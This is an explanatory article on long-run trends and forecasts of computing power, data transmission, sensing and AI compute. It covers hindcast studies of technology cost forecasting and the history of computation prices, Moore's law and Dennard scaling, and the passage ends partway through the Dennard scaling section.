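# Long-run projections of computing power, data transmission and sensing, and of machine labour in research

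## Units, growth rates and what a projection assumes

The price of a calculation has fallen roughly exponentially for more than a century. The amounts of data that networks carry and that instruments record about the physical world have also grown fast in recent decades, though at rates that differ between technologies and change over time. Engineers, companies and forecasters have projected these trends anywhere from five to fifty years ahead, and a fair number of their projections are now old enough to check against what happened. Newer projections concern how much of the thinking in research (reading, designing, coding, analysing) machines could do.

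Researchers tend to use all the computing, data and measurement they can get. Weather models run on finer grids when computing gets cheaper, and faster sequencing instruments let a single laboratory routinely do projects that once needed a consortium. More computing has also produced AI systems that do some of the research themselves. According to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Some of that increase may come from authors disclosing AI use more often, but it is large for four months.

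### Three quantities and their units

Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A person with pencil and paper might need a minute to multiply two eight-digit numbers, or about 0.02 FLOP/s. A recent laptop manages very roughly $10^{12}$ FLOP/s, and one Nvidia H100, a chip that spread through AI data centres from 2023, about $10^{15}$. The fastest machine in the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflop/s, or about $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

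Two such figures are comparable only if the operations are alike. TOP500 times its machines on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the same chip can process much faster, and AI figures usually come from the manufacturer's data sheet rather than a timed run. Both practices raise the figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses this basis to put Colossus, a machine built by the AI company xAI, at $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s in March 2025. That is about 90 times LineShine's score, partly because the two were counted differently. LineShine runs 3.6 times faster when it mixes in shorter numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. That would reduce Colossus's lead to about 25 times, though this still compares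 Colossus's theoretical peak with LineShine's measured speed.

Data transmission is measured in bits per second. A dial-up modem carried at most 56,000, an ADSL2+ telephone line carries up to 24 million, and a gigabit Ethernet cable carries a billion. "Bandwidth" here means this data rate. Radio engineers also use the word for the width of a frequency band in hertz, which affects the data rate, as does noise on the channel. The rates that providers advertise are maximums, because protocols and resending lost packets take up part of the capacity.

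Sensing has no unit that everybody uses. Zook and Schroeder (2008), in *Sensors as Information Transducers*, treat a sensor as a communication channel from the physical world and take its bit rate as an important figure of merit. Two properties set that rate. The dynamic range, from the faintest signal that stands out from the noise to the strongest the sensor can handle, determines how many bits one reading is worth. The response time determines how many fresh readings the sensor can give per second. Multiplying the two gives bits per second:

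- a thermometer with 12-bit readings, read once a second: 12 bit/s
- one channel of CD-quality sound, 44,100 samples a second at 16 bits: about 706,000 bit/s
- uncompressed high-definition video (1920 × 1080 pixels, 24 bits each, 30 frames a second): about 1.5 billion bit/s

The last figure is more than a gigabit cable can carry, which is one reason why cameras compress their output. It also shows a weakness of the measure, which counts repeated data in full. Most pixels hardly change from one frame to the next, and most thermometer readings repeat the one before. A thermometer that reported only changes would send far fewer bits and give the same information about the room. Zook and Schroeder explicitly count capacity, regardless of how much of it is meaningful.

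### Growth factors, doubling times and decades

Suppose a quantity $x$ grows by the same factor $g$ every year. After $t$ years it stands at $x_0 g^t$. The doubling time $T$ is the number of years for which $g^T = 2$, so

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}, \qquad g = 2^{1/T}, \qquad \text{growth per decade} = g^{10}.$$

If growth is 60% a year, then $g = 1.6$ and the doubling time is $T = 0.693 / 0.470 = 1.47$ years, or just under 18 months. Growth over a decade is a factor of $1.6^{10}$, or about 110. Sixty per cent a year, a doubling every 18 months and a hundredfold per decade therefore describe nearly the same trend. Some authors prefer orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is $\log_{10} g$, here about 0.2.

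Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives a good estimate of the doubling time in years only when growth is slow, as with bank interest. At about 60% a year, it gives 14 months instead of 18. Growth of "2.5× a year" is an increase of 150%, though it is often misread as 250%.

Small differences in $g$ become large over a decade. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. If the central rate held for ten years, performance per dollar would improve 54-fold, compared with 22-fold at the lower end of the interval and about 159-fold at the upper end. Growth was also uneven within the period. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

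### Four things that "growth of computing" can mean

A growth rate for computing can refer to the best single device, the performance that a dollar buys, the total installed in the world, or the amount somebody uses for a task. These rates can differ widely, as they do for AI chips.

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of chips in the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2025. AI chips in general improved more slowly, at about 1.38× a year for 16-bit arithmetic, because the leading supercomputers use the best ones. Performance per dollar grew 1.49× a year. The best chips have also become more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much in constant dollars, so performance per dollar rose by a factor of about 37. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that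 the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

| What grows | Factor per year | Doubling time | If it lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single chip | 1.6 | 18 months | 110× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49 | 21 months | 54× |
| Total installed worldwide | 3 | 7.6 months | 59,000× |
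| Used to train a frontier model | 5 | 5.2 months | 10 million× |

The periods do not match exactly, and the installed figure rests on a single year, but these problems are far too small to explain the gap between the first two rows and the last two. The gap is mostly due to increased spending. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Growth factors multiply, and 1.7 times 1.49 is 2.5, which is also Epoch AI's figure for the yearly growth in computing power sold per quarter, although the inputs are too rough to expect such a close match. The stock grew faster than sales in 2025 because sales had surged about sixfold in 2023, and the older stock was still small compared with the new deliveries. Some of the computing power sold is also not yet running. By the end of 2025 buyers had taken about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million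 were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

One user's computing power can grow faster than the world's total for a while, because that user can take a larger share or run the same chips for longer. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year while the world's grew 3×. This cannot continue indefinitely, because if two developers together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and their share grows by a third each year, they hold about 80% within five years, and after that they can grow no faster than the total.

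Picking the wrong series can make rapid growth look like almost none. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the combined performance of its 500 machines rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s in the half-year to June 2026. By November it had reached only 19.57, a gain of 4.4% according to Tom's Hardware, and the ten fastest machines were the same as in June. Growth over the full year was about 31%. Meanwhile, Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest single AI data centre had been doubling every seven months since August 2024. The new hardware was going to companies that mostly do not enter the TOP500 ranking.

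### Straight lines and S-curves

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of $x_0 g^t$ gives $\log x_0 + t \log g$, which is linear in $t$ with slope $\log g$. Steady exponential growth therefore plots as a straight line, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend. The scale also makes large errors look small. On an axis that covers ten orders of magnitude, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only 3% of the chart's height, which is hard to see even though an error of that size would matter in a budget.

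A straight line in the past does not reveal whether a ceiling lies ahead. The standard model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, one of a family of S-shaped curves:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right) y$$

Here $k$ is the initial growth rate and $L$ the ceiling. While $y$ is far below $L$, the bracket is close to 1, so $dy/dt \approx ky$, the equation of an exponential. The logistic curve falls below the exponential it initially follows by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% lower, far less than the scatter in measurements of computing performance. Yet a quantity that has been growing by 60% a year is then only about six years from the midpoint of the logistic curve, where its growth rate has halved.

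Real processes can be harder to project than a logistic curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, construct an S-curve whose ceiling does not affect growth until the quantity reaches half of it. Curves with ceilings of 1 and 5 coincide exactly until the quantity reaches 0.5, so even unlimited perfect data from before that point could not distinguish them. Something similar can happen when a technology spreads first among enthusiasts and later among everyone else, since the enthusiasts' behaviour may be a poor guide to everyone else's.

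Fitting an S-curve instead of an exponential does not solve this problem, and it introduces another error. Sandberg and colleagues show that such fits tend to place the turning point close to the present, whenever they are made. Forecasters have predicted for decades that world oil production would soon peak, while production kept rising. A July 2020 paper predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, attributes the bias to the fitting procedure, which flattens the curve as early and as low as it can, whatever program the forecaster uses. Noisier data make the bias worse.

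A long exponential can also consist of several S-curves in a row, with a new technology taking over as the old one's curve flattens. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, covers only one stretch of the much longer fall in the price of computing. The curve for the present technology does not show whether the next one will arrive in time.

### Ways of projecting

Forecasters in this area rely on six main methods.

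- Extending a fitted trend means drawing the best straight line through past data on a logarithmic scale and continuing it, on the assumption that whatever drove the old rate will keep doing so.
- A learning curve ties cost to the number of units ever produced instead of to the calendar, so its user also needs a forecast of production.
- In an industry roadmap, companies and engineers agree on targets for the coming years and list the problems they would have to solve to meet them.
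- A bottom-up analysis of constraints adds up what a given amount of growth would require, such as electricity, chips and money, to find which of them would run short first.
- Physical limits, such as the speed of light or the least energy that erasing a bit can take, give a ceiling but no date for reaching it.
- An expert survey collects dates or probabilities from people who know the field.

Many projections combine extrapolated trends with an analysis of constraints. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5× a year since 2019, while hardware cost had grown 1.9× and power demand 2×. If these rates continued to June 2030, the leading machine would perform $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP/s, contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. Chip production and investors' commitments looked sufficient to them, but 9 GW is the output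 of nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site draws. They expected power to be the first constraint to limit growth unless developers spread training over several locations.

The growth trend itself is less firm than the list of constraints might suggest. Colossus in March 2025 had a little over 50 times the performance of Summit, the leading machine at the start of 2019. That is growth of about 1.9× a year, well below the 2.5× that Pilz and colleagues fitted to 57 systems. Their fit is sounder than a line through two points. They also note that several machines from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend, and that these were mostly used for science, not large AI training runs. But continuing from Colossus at 1.9× a year gives about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s in mid-2030, less than a third of the published figure.

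## How well fitted trends have predicted the cost of technologies

Researchers can test how well fitted trends forecast by using past data, without waiting decades for new results. In a hindcast, they fit a rule to the data up to some past year, use it to predict the following years and compare the predictions with what happened. They repeat this from every possible starting year for many technologies, which gives them thousands of forecasts from which to measure how large the errors usually are and how much they grow further ahead.

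Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected data on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium, beer and many industrial chemicals. They measured progress by the cost or price of one unit, adjusted for inflation. They used every series they could find that kept the same unit throughout and had both cost and production figures for at least ten consecutive years. The longest series covered 39 years.

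### Cost against time and cost against production

The simplest rule they tested is that cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

$$c_t = c_0 e^{\mu t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper. Nagy and colleagues call this rule "Moore's law", a term that usually refers only to the doubling of transistors per chip, so "the exponential rule" is a less confusing name.

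Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aeroplane costs by Theodore Wright. It is the usual formula for a learning curve, with $x$ standing for cumulative production:

$$c = B x^{-w}$$

Each doubling of cumulative production then cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is about 20% when $w = 0.33$. People often attribute this to learning by doing, since a factory that has made more units has had more chances to find improvements.

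The two rules appear to make opposite claims about what drives progress, but they give the same forecasts if production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production is $x_t = A e^{gt}$. Then $t = \ln(x_t/A)/g$, and putting this into the exponential rule gives

$$c = c_0 \left(\frac{x}{A}\right)^{\mu/g}$$

which is Wright's law with $w = -\mu/g$. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Solar panels are a good example. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated $w$ at 0.38 and the growth of cumulative production at 0.318 a year in logarithms. Multiplying the two gives a yearly fall in log cost of 0.1209. When they ignored production and fitted the exponential rule directly, they got 0.1213.

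Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for nearly all of their 62 technologies, and that the measured $w$ was close to $-\mu/g$. As this would suggest, Wright's law and the exponential rule scored almost equally well in their hindcasts. Wright's law was slightly better, mainly at long horizons, where its advantage was close to statistically significant.

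Nagy and colleagues also tested four other rules. Goddard's rule makes cost depend only on the current year's production, as it would if only economies of scale mattered. Its short-range forecasts were a little worse, which suggests that accumulated experience adds some information. A one-year lag in Wright's law made little difference. Adding Goddard's variable to Wright's law made long-range forecasts worse, probably because the extra parameter fitted noise. A rule that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

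The remaining five rules gave 37,745 forecast errors. The square root of the logarithmic error started at 0.16 to 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 for each year ahead. If the logarithms are base 10, as in the paper's charts, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Forecast error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Beer, sodium and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

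Lafond and colleagues showed that cumulative production is smooth because adding up production averages out its fluctuations. If production grows by 10% a year with a volatility of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production has a volatility of only about 2 points. Predicting costs from cumulative production is then much like predicting them from time. In their hindcasts of 51 technologies, the two rules usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate, even though they gave it the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have.

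Production can be harder to forecast than cost. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) extrapolated the growth of solar energy since 1983, 42.5% a year, and found that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They gave no error bars for this simple extrapolation, and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend. As of 2026, solar still supplies far less than 20%.

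The rules differ much more in their implications for policy. If production causes costs to fall, a government can make a technology cheaper by subsidising its deployment. If costs fall with time regardless, the subsidy only buys more units at today's price. Hindcasts on steadily growing technologies cannot show which is true, and causation may also run the other way, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Some evidence favours time as the cause. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved a lot before anyone produced them in quantity. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), by Christopher Magee and colleagues at MIT, found exponential improvement even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. But a 2008 test by Stephan Alberth found Wright's law far superior, though it used a different method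 and fewer technologies than the later studies.

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares the exponential rule with three versions of Wright's law in a hindcast of renewable energy costs in individual countries. In two versions, a country's costs depend on its own cumulative deployment, with either a national learning rate or one shared by all countries. In the third, which the paper uses for its forecasts, costs depend on cumulative deployment worldwide. If that version is right, a country that installs few solar panels still gets most of the benefit of the panels that others install, and its subsidies do little to lower its own costs.

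### Where the errors come from

Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and forecast along that line, even if the latest price was well above or below it. Their forecast for solar electricity therefore begins with a sudden drop, because prices had risen above the trend in the last years of their data. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price instead. They treat log cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

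$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year the log cost changes by the drift $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$ with standard deviation $K$. A $K$ of 0.2 means the change in a typical year is off the trend by about 20%. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after a bad year the cost continues from its higher level and has no tendency to return to the old trend line.

A forecaster who has observed $m$ yearly changes would naturally estimate the drift, $\hat\mu$, as their average and predict the cost $\tau$ years ahead as $y_t + \hat\mu\tau$. This forecast can go wrong in two ways.

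- There will be $\tau$ new shocks. Each has variance $K^2$, so together they contribute $\tau K^2$.
- The estimated drift is the average of $m$ noisy numbers, so it has a variance of $K^2/m$. The forecaster repeats this mistake every year for $\tau$ years, which multiplies the error by $\tau$ and its variance by $\tau^2$. This contributes $\tau^2 K^2/m$.

Past and future shocks are independent in the simple model, so the variances add up:

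$$\text{variance of the error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The second term is larger than the first whenever $\tau$ is larger than $m$. So when somebody forecasts further ahead than their data reach back, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the trend, even if the trend never changes.

If $K = 0.2$ and $m = 20$, the variance ten years ahead is $0.04 \times (10 + 5) = 0.6$, so one standard deviation is 0.77 in logarithms, or a factor of $e^{0.77} \approx 2.2$. Thirty years ahead, the variance is $0.04 \times (30 + 45) = 3$, which gives a factor of about 5.6. Roughly a third of outcomes should differ from the forecast by more than these factors.

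The formula treats $K$ as known, but in practice the forecaster estimates it from the same $m$ changes. This multiplies the expected squared error (measured in units of the estimated $K$) by $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which is a 12% increase for $m = 20$ and a doubling for $m = 5$.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, mostly from the same database, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. They made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead from six-year windows of data ($m = 5$), which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each forecast error by the technology's volatility so that they could pool results for technologies as different as milk and computer memory.

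The errors grew with the horizon much as $\tau + \tau^2/m$ predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. The likely reason is that shocks are correlated: a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one. Part of this may come from the data, because averaging prices over each year creates such a correlation even if none existed before. Farmer and Lafond added it to the model by letting a fraction $\theta$ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. If $A$ stands for $\tau + \tau^2/m$, the variance becomes

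$$K^2 \, \frac{\left[(1+\theta)^2 - 2\theta/m\right] A - 2\theta}{1+\theta^2}$$

They obtained the best match with $\theta = 0.63$, which nearly doubles the variance at long horizons. For the same example of $K = 0.2$ and $m = 20$, one standard deviation then looks like this:

| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks ($\theta = 0.63$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.9 |
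| 10 | factor of 2.2 | factor of 2.8 |
| 20 | factor of 3.5 | factor of 5.6 |
| 30 | factor of 5.6 | factor of 10.5 |

The value 0.63 is partly a correction factor. When Farmer and Lafond estimated $\theta$ directly from the price series, they got an average of about 0.25, but a model with that value failed their statistical test because it predicted smaller errors than had occurred. They chose 0.63 to match the actual errors, so it may also compensate for other faults in the model, and they admit that they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. The larger value is still useful for forecasting, since it gives error bars of about the right width at nearly every horizon from one to twenty years.

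### Fast-improving technologies are more volatile

Technologies that improve quickly also have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that the volatility, $K$, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. For milk, the yearly fall and the volatility are both about 0.02. For transistors, the yearly fall is 0.50 and the volatility is 0.24. For DRAM, the main type of computer memory, they are 0.45 and 0.38.

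This makes the price of a fast-improving technology harder to predict, but it has less effect on the date at which the technology reaches a given price. Suppose two technologies follow Farmer and Lafond's line, and log cost falls by 0.05 a year for one and 0.5 a year for the other. With 20 years of data and correlated shocks, a ten-year forecast has a standard deviation of a factor of 1.35 for the slow one and about 8 for the fast one. At its normal rate of progress, the slow one takes six years to fall in cost by a factor of 1.35, while the fast one takes about four years to fall by a factor of 8. A forecast of computing prices that is off by a factor of 8 may therefore misjudge the date of a given price by only a few years.

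A forecast by the technology columnist Peter Coffee illustrates such errors. In 1995 he projected processor speed and price to 2005 by drawing a line through the figures for two Intel processors, one from 1988 and one from 1993. Two points are little data, though Farmer and Lafond's estimate of the drift also depends only on the first and last observations, because the ones in between cancel out when the changes are averaged. In *Dont Sell Tech Growth Short* (Coffee, 2006), he found that he could buy seven times the computing he had projected for 60% less money. He calculated that price-performance was almost 12 times his forecast, but his figures imply about 17 times.

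For a forecast made 13 years ahead from five years of data, with the volatility of transistors, the formula for correlated shocks gives a standard deviation of a factor of 8.5. Coffee's projection was off by a factor of 17, which is only about 1.3 standard deviations and therefore fairly ordinary. He warned his audience in 1995 that the projection was a bit daring, but he had no error bars with which to show them that it could easily be ten times too high or too low.

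Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar panels. The price had fallen from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, and log cost had been falling by about 0.10 a year since 1980. With 33 yearly changes and a volatility of 0.15, the method gives a median price of $0.15 per watt for 2030, with a 95% interval from about $0.02 to well over $1. They put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The interval is wide mainly because prices departed from the trend for a period in the early 2000s, which raised the estimated volatility.

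### Why some technologies improve faster than others

Magee and colleagues tried to explain the rate of improvement, which extrapolation takes as given. They measured performance instead of cost in 28 technological domains, each a set of products that use one body of knowledge for one function. According to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), they used 71 performance measures and found exponential improvement in all 28 domains. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) puts the rates at 3.1% to 65% a year and describes each as roughly constant over time.

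These rates are slopes of the logarithm of performance. At 3.1% a year, performance doubles in 22 years and improves by about a third in a decade. At 65% a year, it doubles in 13 months and improves more than 600-fold in a decade. A general growth rate for "technology" would be of little use for forecasting a technology at either end of this range.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) offers an explanation of why technologies improve exponentially and why their rates of improvement differ. Inventors make new ideas largely by combining old ones, often borrowing from another field. The Wright brothers, for instance, took the idea of active control from cycling and that of steering with the wingtips from birds. The more ideas exist, the more combinations are possible, so the stock of ideas grows roughly in proportion to its size. Combinations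 of a fixed stock would eventually run out, but in the model science keeps supplying new basic ideas. All domains draw on the same stock, and two properties of a domain determine how much it benefits.

One factor is how strongly the components of a product affect one another. An engineer can often improve one part of a computer chip without redesigning the rest. This is harder in machines that carry a lot of power, where a change to one part may create waste heat or leave it mismatched with the part it feeds. Engineers then can't use a good idea until somebody has solved the problems it causes elsewhere. The more such links a typical component has, the fewer new ideas engineers can use.

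The other is how performance scales with the dimensions that designers can change. Halving the width of a transistor and the spacing around it fits four times as many into the same area. An equally clever idea gives a much smaller gain in a domain where performance depends only weakly on size. Making things larger can also help. Basnet and Magee cite an estimate that doubling the size of a blast furnace reduces its cost by about 40%.

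This account would explain why information technologies are near the top of the range and energy-handling machines are usually lower. It would be more convincing if somebody had measured the interactions and scaling exponents in advance and used them to predict rates in new domains. Basnet and Magee call for such independent tests. Magee's group has also built a statistical model that estimates improvement rates from patent data. Its estimates for the 28 domains are close to the observed rates, but the group fitted the model's coefficients to those same domains, so the match is weak evidence that the model would work for others.

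### How far the hindcasts can be trusted

A database of technologies tracked for decades will contain too many successes. Lafond and colleagues expect a strong sample bias in their data because the series come from published experience curves. Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil, maize, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, saying that they wanted to forecast technologies that improve. They repeated their analysis on random halves of the remaining 53 and found that errors grew with the horizon in the same way. This rules out the possibility that a few technologies drive the result, but it doesn't remove the selection bias, because both halves come from the same biased sample.

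I think a more serious problem is that the selection used information from the future.

Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at the full series, including the years that their hindcasts were meant to predict. They therefore excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out, and expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The published error rates therefore apply to technologies that kept improving. Forecasts for young technologies are likely to have larger errors, mostly in the optimistic direction.

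The products counted as one unit also change over time. A television from 1970 and one from 2010 both count as one television, and a transistor inside a modern chip performs very differently from an early one sold separately. Rules that made power stations cleaner and safer also raised the price of a kilowatt-hour. Nagy and colleagues, like Farmer and Lafond, reply that bad units add noise, so better data would probably make forecasts more accurate. Farmer and Lafond add that dropping every questionable series would leave them with little data. The argument about noise works for random errors but less well for steady improvements in quality, because a forecast can predict the price per television accurately and still miss much of the progress in televisions.

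Farmer and Lafond say that trends in their data broke several times, and that their hindcasts include the resulting errors. The breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Errors also kept shrinking as they lengthened the history behind each forecast from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as a constant trend would imply. This is some further evidence that trends did not change often, because if they had, old data would have been misleading and long histories would have produced worse forecasts than short ones.

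But the sample contains fewer opportunities for large breaks in trend than its size suggests. About three quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Those series end just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the cost of the chemical industry's main raw material, so they can't be used to test forecasts across it. The hindcasts also stop at 20 years. Beyond about 11 years, there are signs that progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few series are long enough to test this well.

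Computing may instead improve faster than exponentially. Both groups cite studies in which information technology's rate of improvement rose over long periods. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over about 50 years or less.

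## The price and energy cost of computation since the nineteenth century

The price record for computing goes back further than any series in those hindcasts, because businesses paid clerks to do arithmetic long before machines could do it. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares clerks, adding machines and computers on one scale from 1850 to 2006.

### Comparing a clerk with a computer

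His unit of computer power is the speed of a person with pencil and paper who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. He rated 253 devices against this unit.

No single test works for all of them, so he joined several together. Commercial machines before the Second World War did little except add, so their addition time is enough. For early computers he used formulas that combine several properties of the machine. One of them, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, is

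$$\text{power} = \frac{6 + \log_2(\text{memory}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{word length})}{(7 \times \text{addition time} + \text{multiplication time})/8}$$

The numerator measures how much information an operation handles, and the denominator is the average time per operation for a workload with seven additions for every multiplication. For recent machines, Nordhaus used benchmark suites, which time a computer on tasks such as compressing files, playing chess and modelling the weather.

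Errors could build up along such a chain, so he had a colleague test a 1.7 GHz Dell directly. It did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. By Moravec's formula, that is 470 billion times the clerk's speed, compared with 410 billion from the chained index. The difference is very small for a scale that spans more than eleven orders of magnitude, though the test covered only arithmetic.

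The early figures are much rougher. Estimates for the same pre-1945 machine can differ by a factor of three. One data point comes from a 1909 test, run by Burroughs to sell its adding machines, in which a clerk was six times as fast with the machine as without it. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, a champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five events.

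Nordhaus calculated the price of computation from each machine's capital cost per hour of use, assuming a 10% real interest rate, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, plus its operating costs. A million computations by hand cost about $458 in 2006 dollars. By 2006, the price had fallen by a factor of about 7 trillion. Relative to wages, it had fallen by a factor of 73 trillion, because wages were much higher by then.

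### When the price fell

Almost all of this happened after the mid-1940s. Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of price and let its slope change every ten years from 1945:

| Period | Yearly fall in log price | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.006 | no clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 0.451 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 0.425 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 0.363 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 0.216 | 3.2 years |
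| 1985–1995 | 0.743 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 1.1 years |

Mechanical calculators made arithmetic cheaper. The median device of 1900 to 1939 computed at about a fifth of the price of a clerk's work. But that is a small gain for so many decades, and the regression can't distinguish the trend before 1945 from zero. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown before 1985.

In *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) divided the same history into three periods and reported that performance per dollar doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year from 1985. Averaging Nordhaus's rates over Gray's dates gives similar doubling times of 7.0, 2.1 and 1.0 years, although Gray's figures look quite different from those in the table, especially at the start. Gray's seven-year figure is an average of half a century of little progress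 and 15 years of very fast progress, and no long stretch between 1890 and 1960 had a doubling time near seven years. The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both authors relied partly on Moravec's work.

The acceleration in progress that Gray tentatively described in 1999 did not last, although it fit the data he had. Nordhaus's rate for 1995 to 2006 is below his rate for the decade before, and AI chips now take closer to two years to double in performance per dollar.

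Official statistics show a much slower fall in computer prices. Nordhaus found that the price of computer power fell by 51% a year in logarithms between 1969 and 2005, compared with about 19% for the US government's index for computers and peripherals. This is partly because a computer contains much more than a processor. In late 2005, Dell sold a PC for $809 with an Intel processor that cost $218. The official index also valued components such as memory instead of measuring how quickly the machine completed a task. Nordhaus's measure is more relevant to a researcher who wants to run a simulation.

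### Moore's law and the effort behind it

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, examined the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Adding components spreads the cost of packaging over more of them, but it also makes more chips come out defective. He noticed that the cheapest number had doubled about every year and projected ten more doublings, to 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling would slow to once every two years around the end of the decade.

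Nordhaus attributes an 18-month doubling to Moore's 1975 forecast, and Gray also gives 18 months for Moore's law. That figure is usually attributed to David House, an Intel executive, who was describing chip performance and allowed for transistors getting faster as well as more numerous.

Moore's two years turned out to be remarkably accurate. Intel's first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. That is a doubling every 2.05 years. (The growth rate given there, 34% a year, is logarithmic. The ordinary rate is 40%.)

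The price of computing was already halving about every year and a half before anyone had made an integrated circuit. Nordhaus estimates that from 1982 to 2001, computer power grew 18% a year faster than would be expected from the number of transistors.

Moore's chart also doesn't show the large increase in research effort behind its steady line. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) divided semiconductor companies' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. They found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled roughly every ten years to keep the growth rate constant.

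Whether this counts as falling productivity depends on how output is measured. Each researcher adds far more transistors to a chip now than in 1971, so productivity has fallen only if output is measured as percentage growth. But percentage growth is the relevant measure for extending a line on a logarithmic chart. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that companies will keep increasing their research effort by about 7% a year, or that something else, perhaps machine labour, will make up the shortfall.

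### Dennard scaling and what replaced it

Until about 2005, making transistors smaller also made them faster and more efficient. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. Suppose an engineer reduces every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 0.7 of the original value.

- The transistor takes up $0.7^2$, or about half, of the area.
- Switching it takes an energy proportional to $CV^2$, where $C$ is the capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and $V$ the voltage. Both shrink to 0.7, so the energy falls to $0.7^3$, or about a third.
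- It can switch about 1.4 times as often.
- Its power is the energy per switch times the switching rate, or $0.7^3 / 0.7 = 0.7^2$, again about half.

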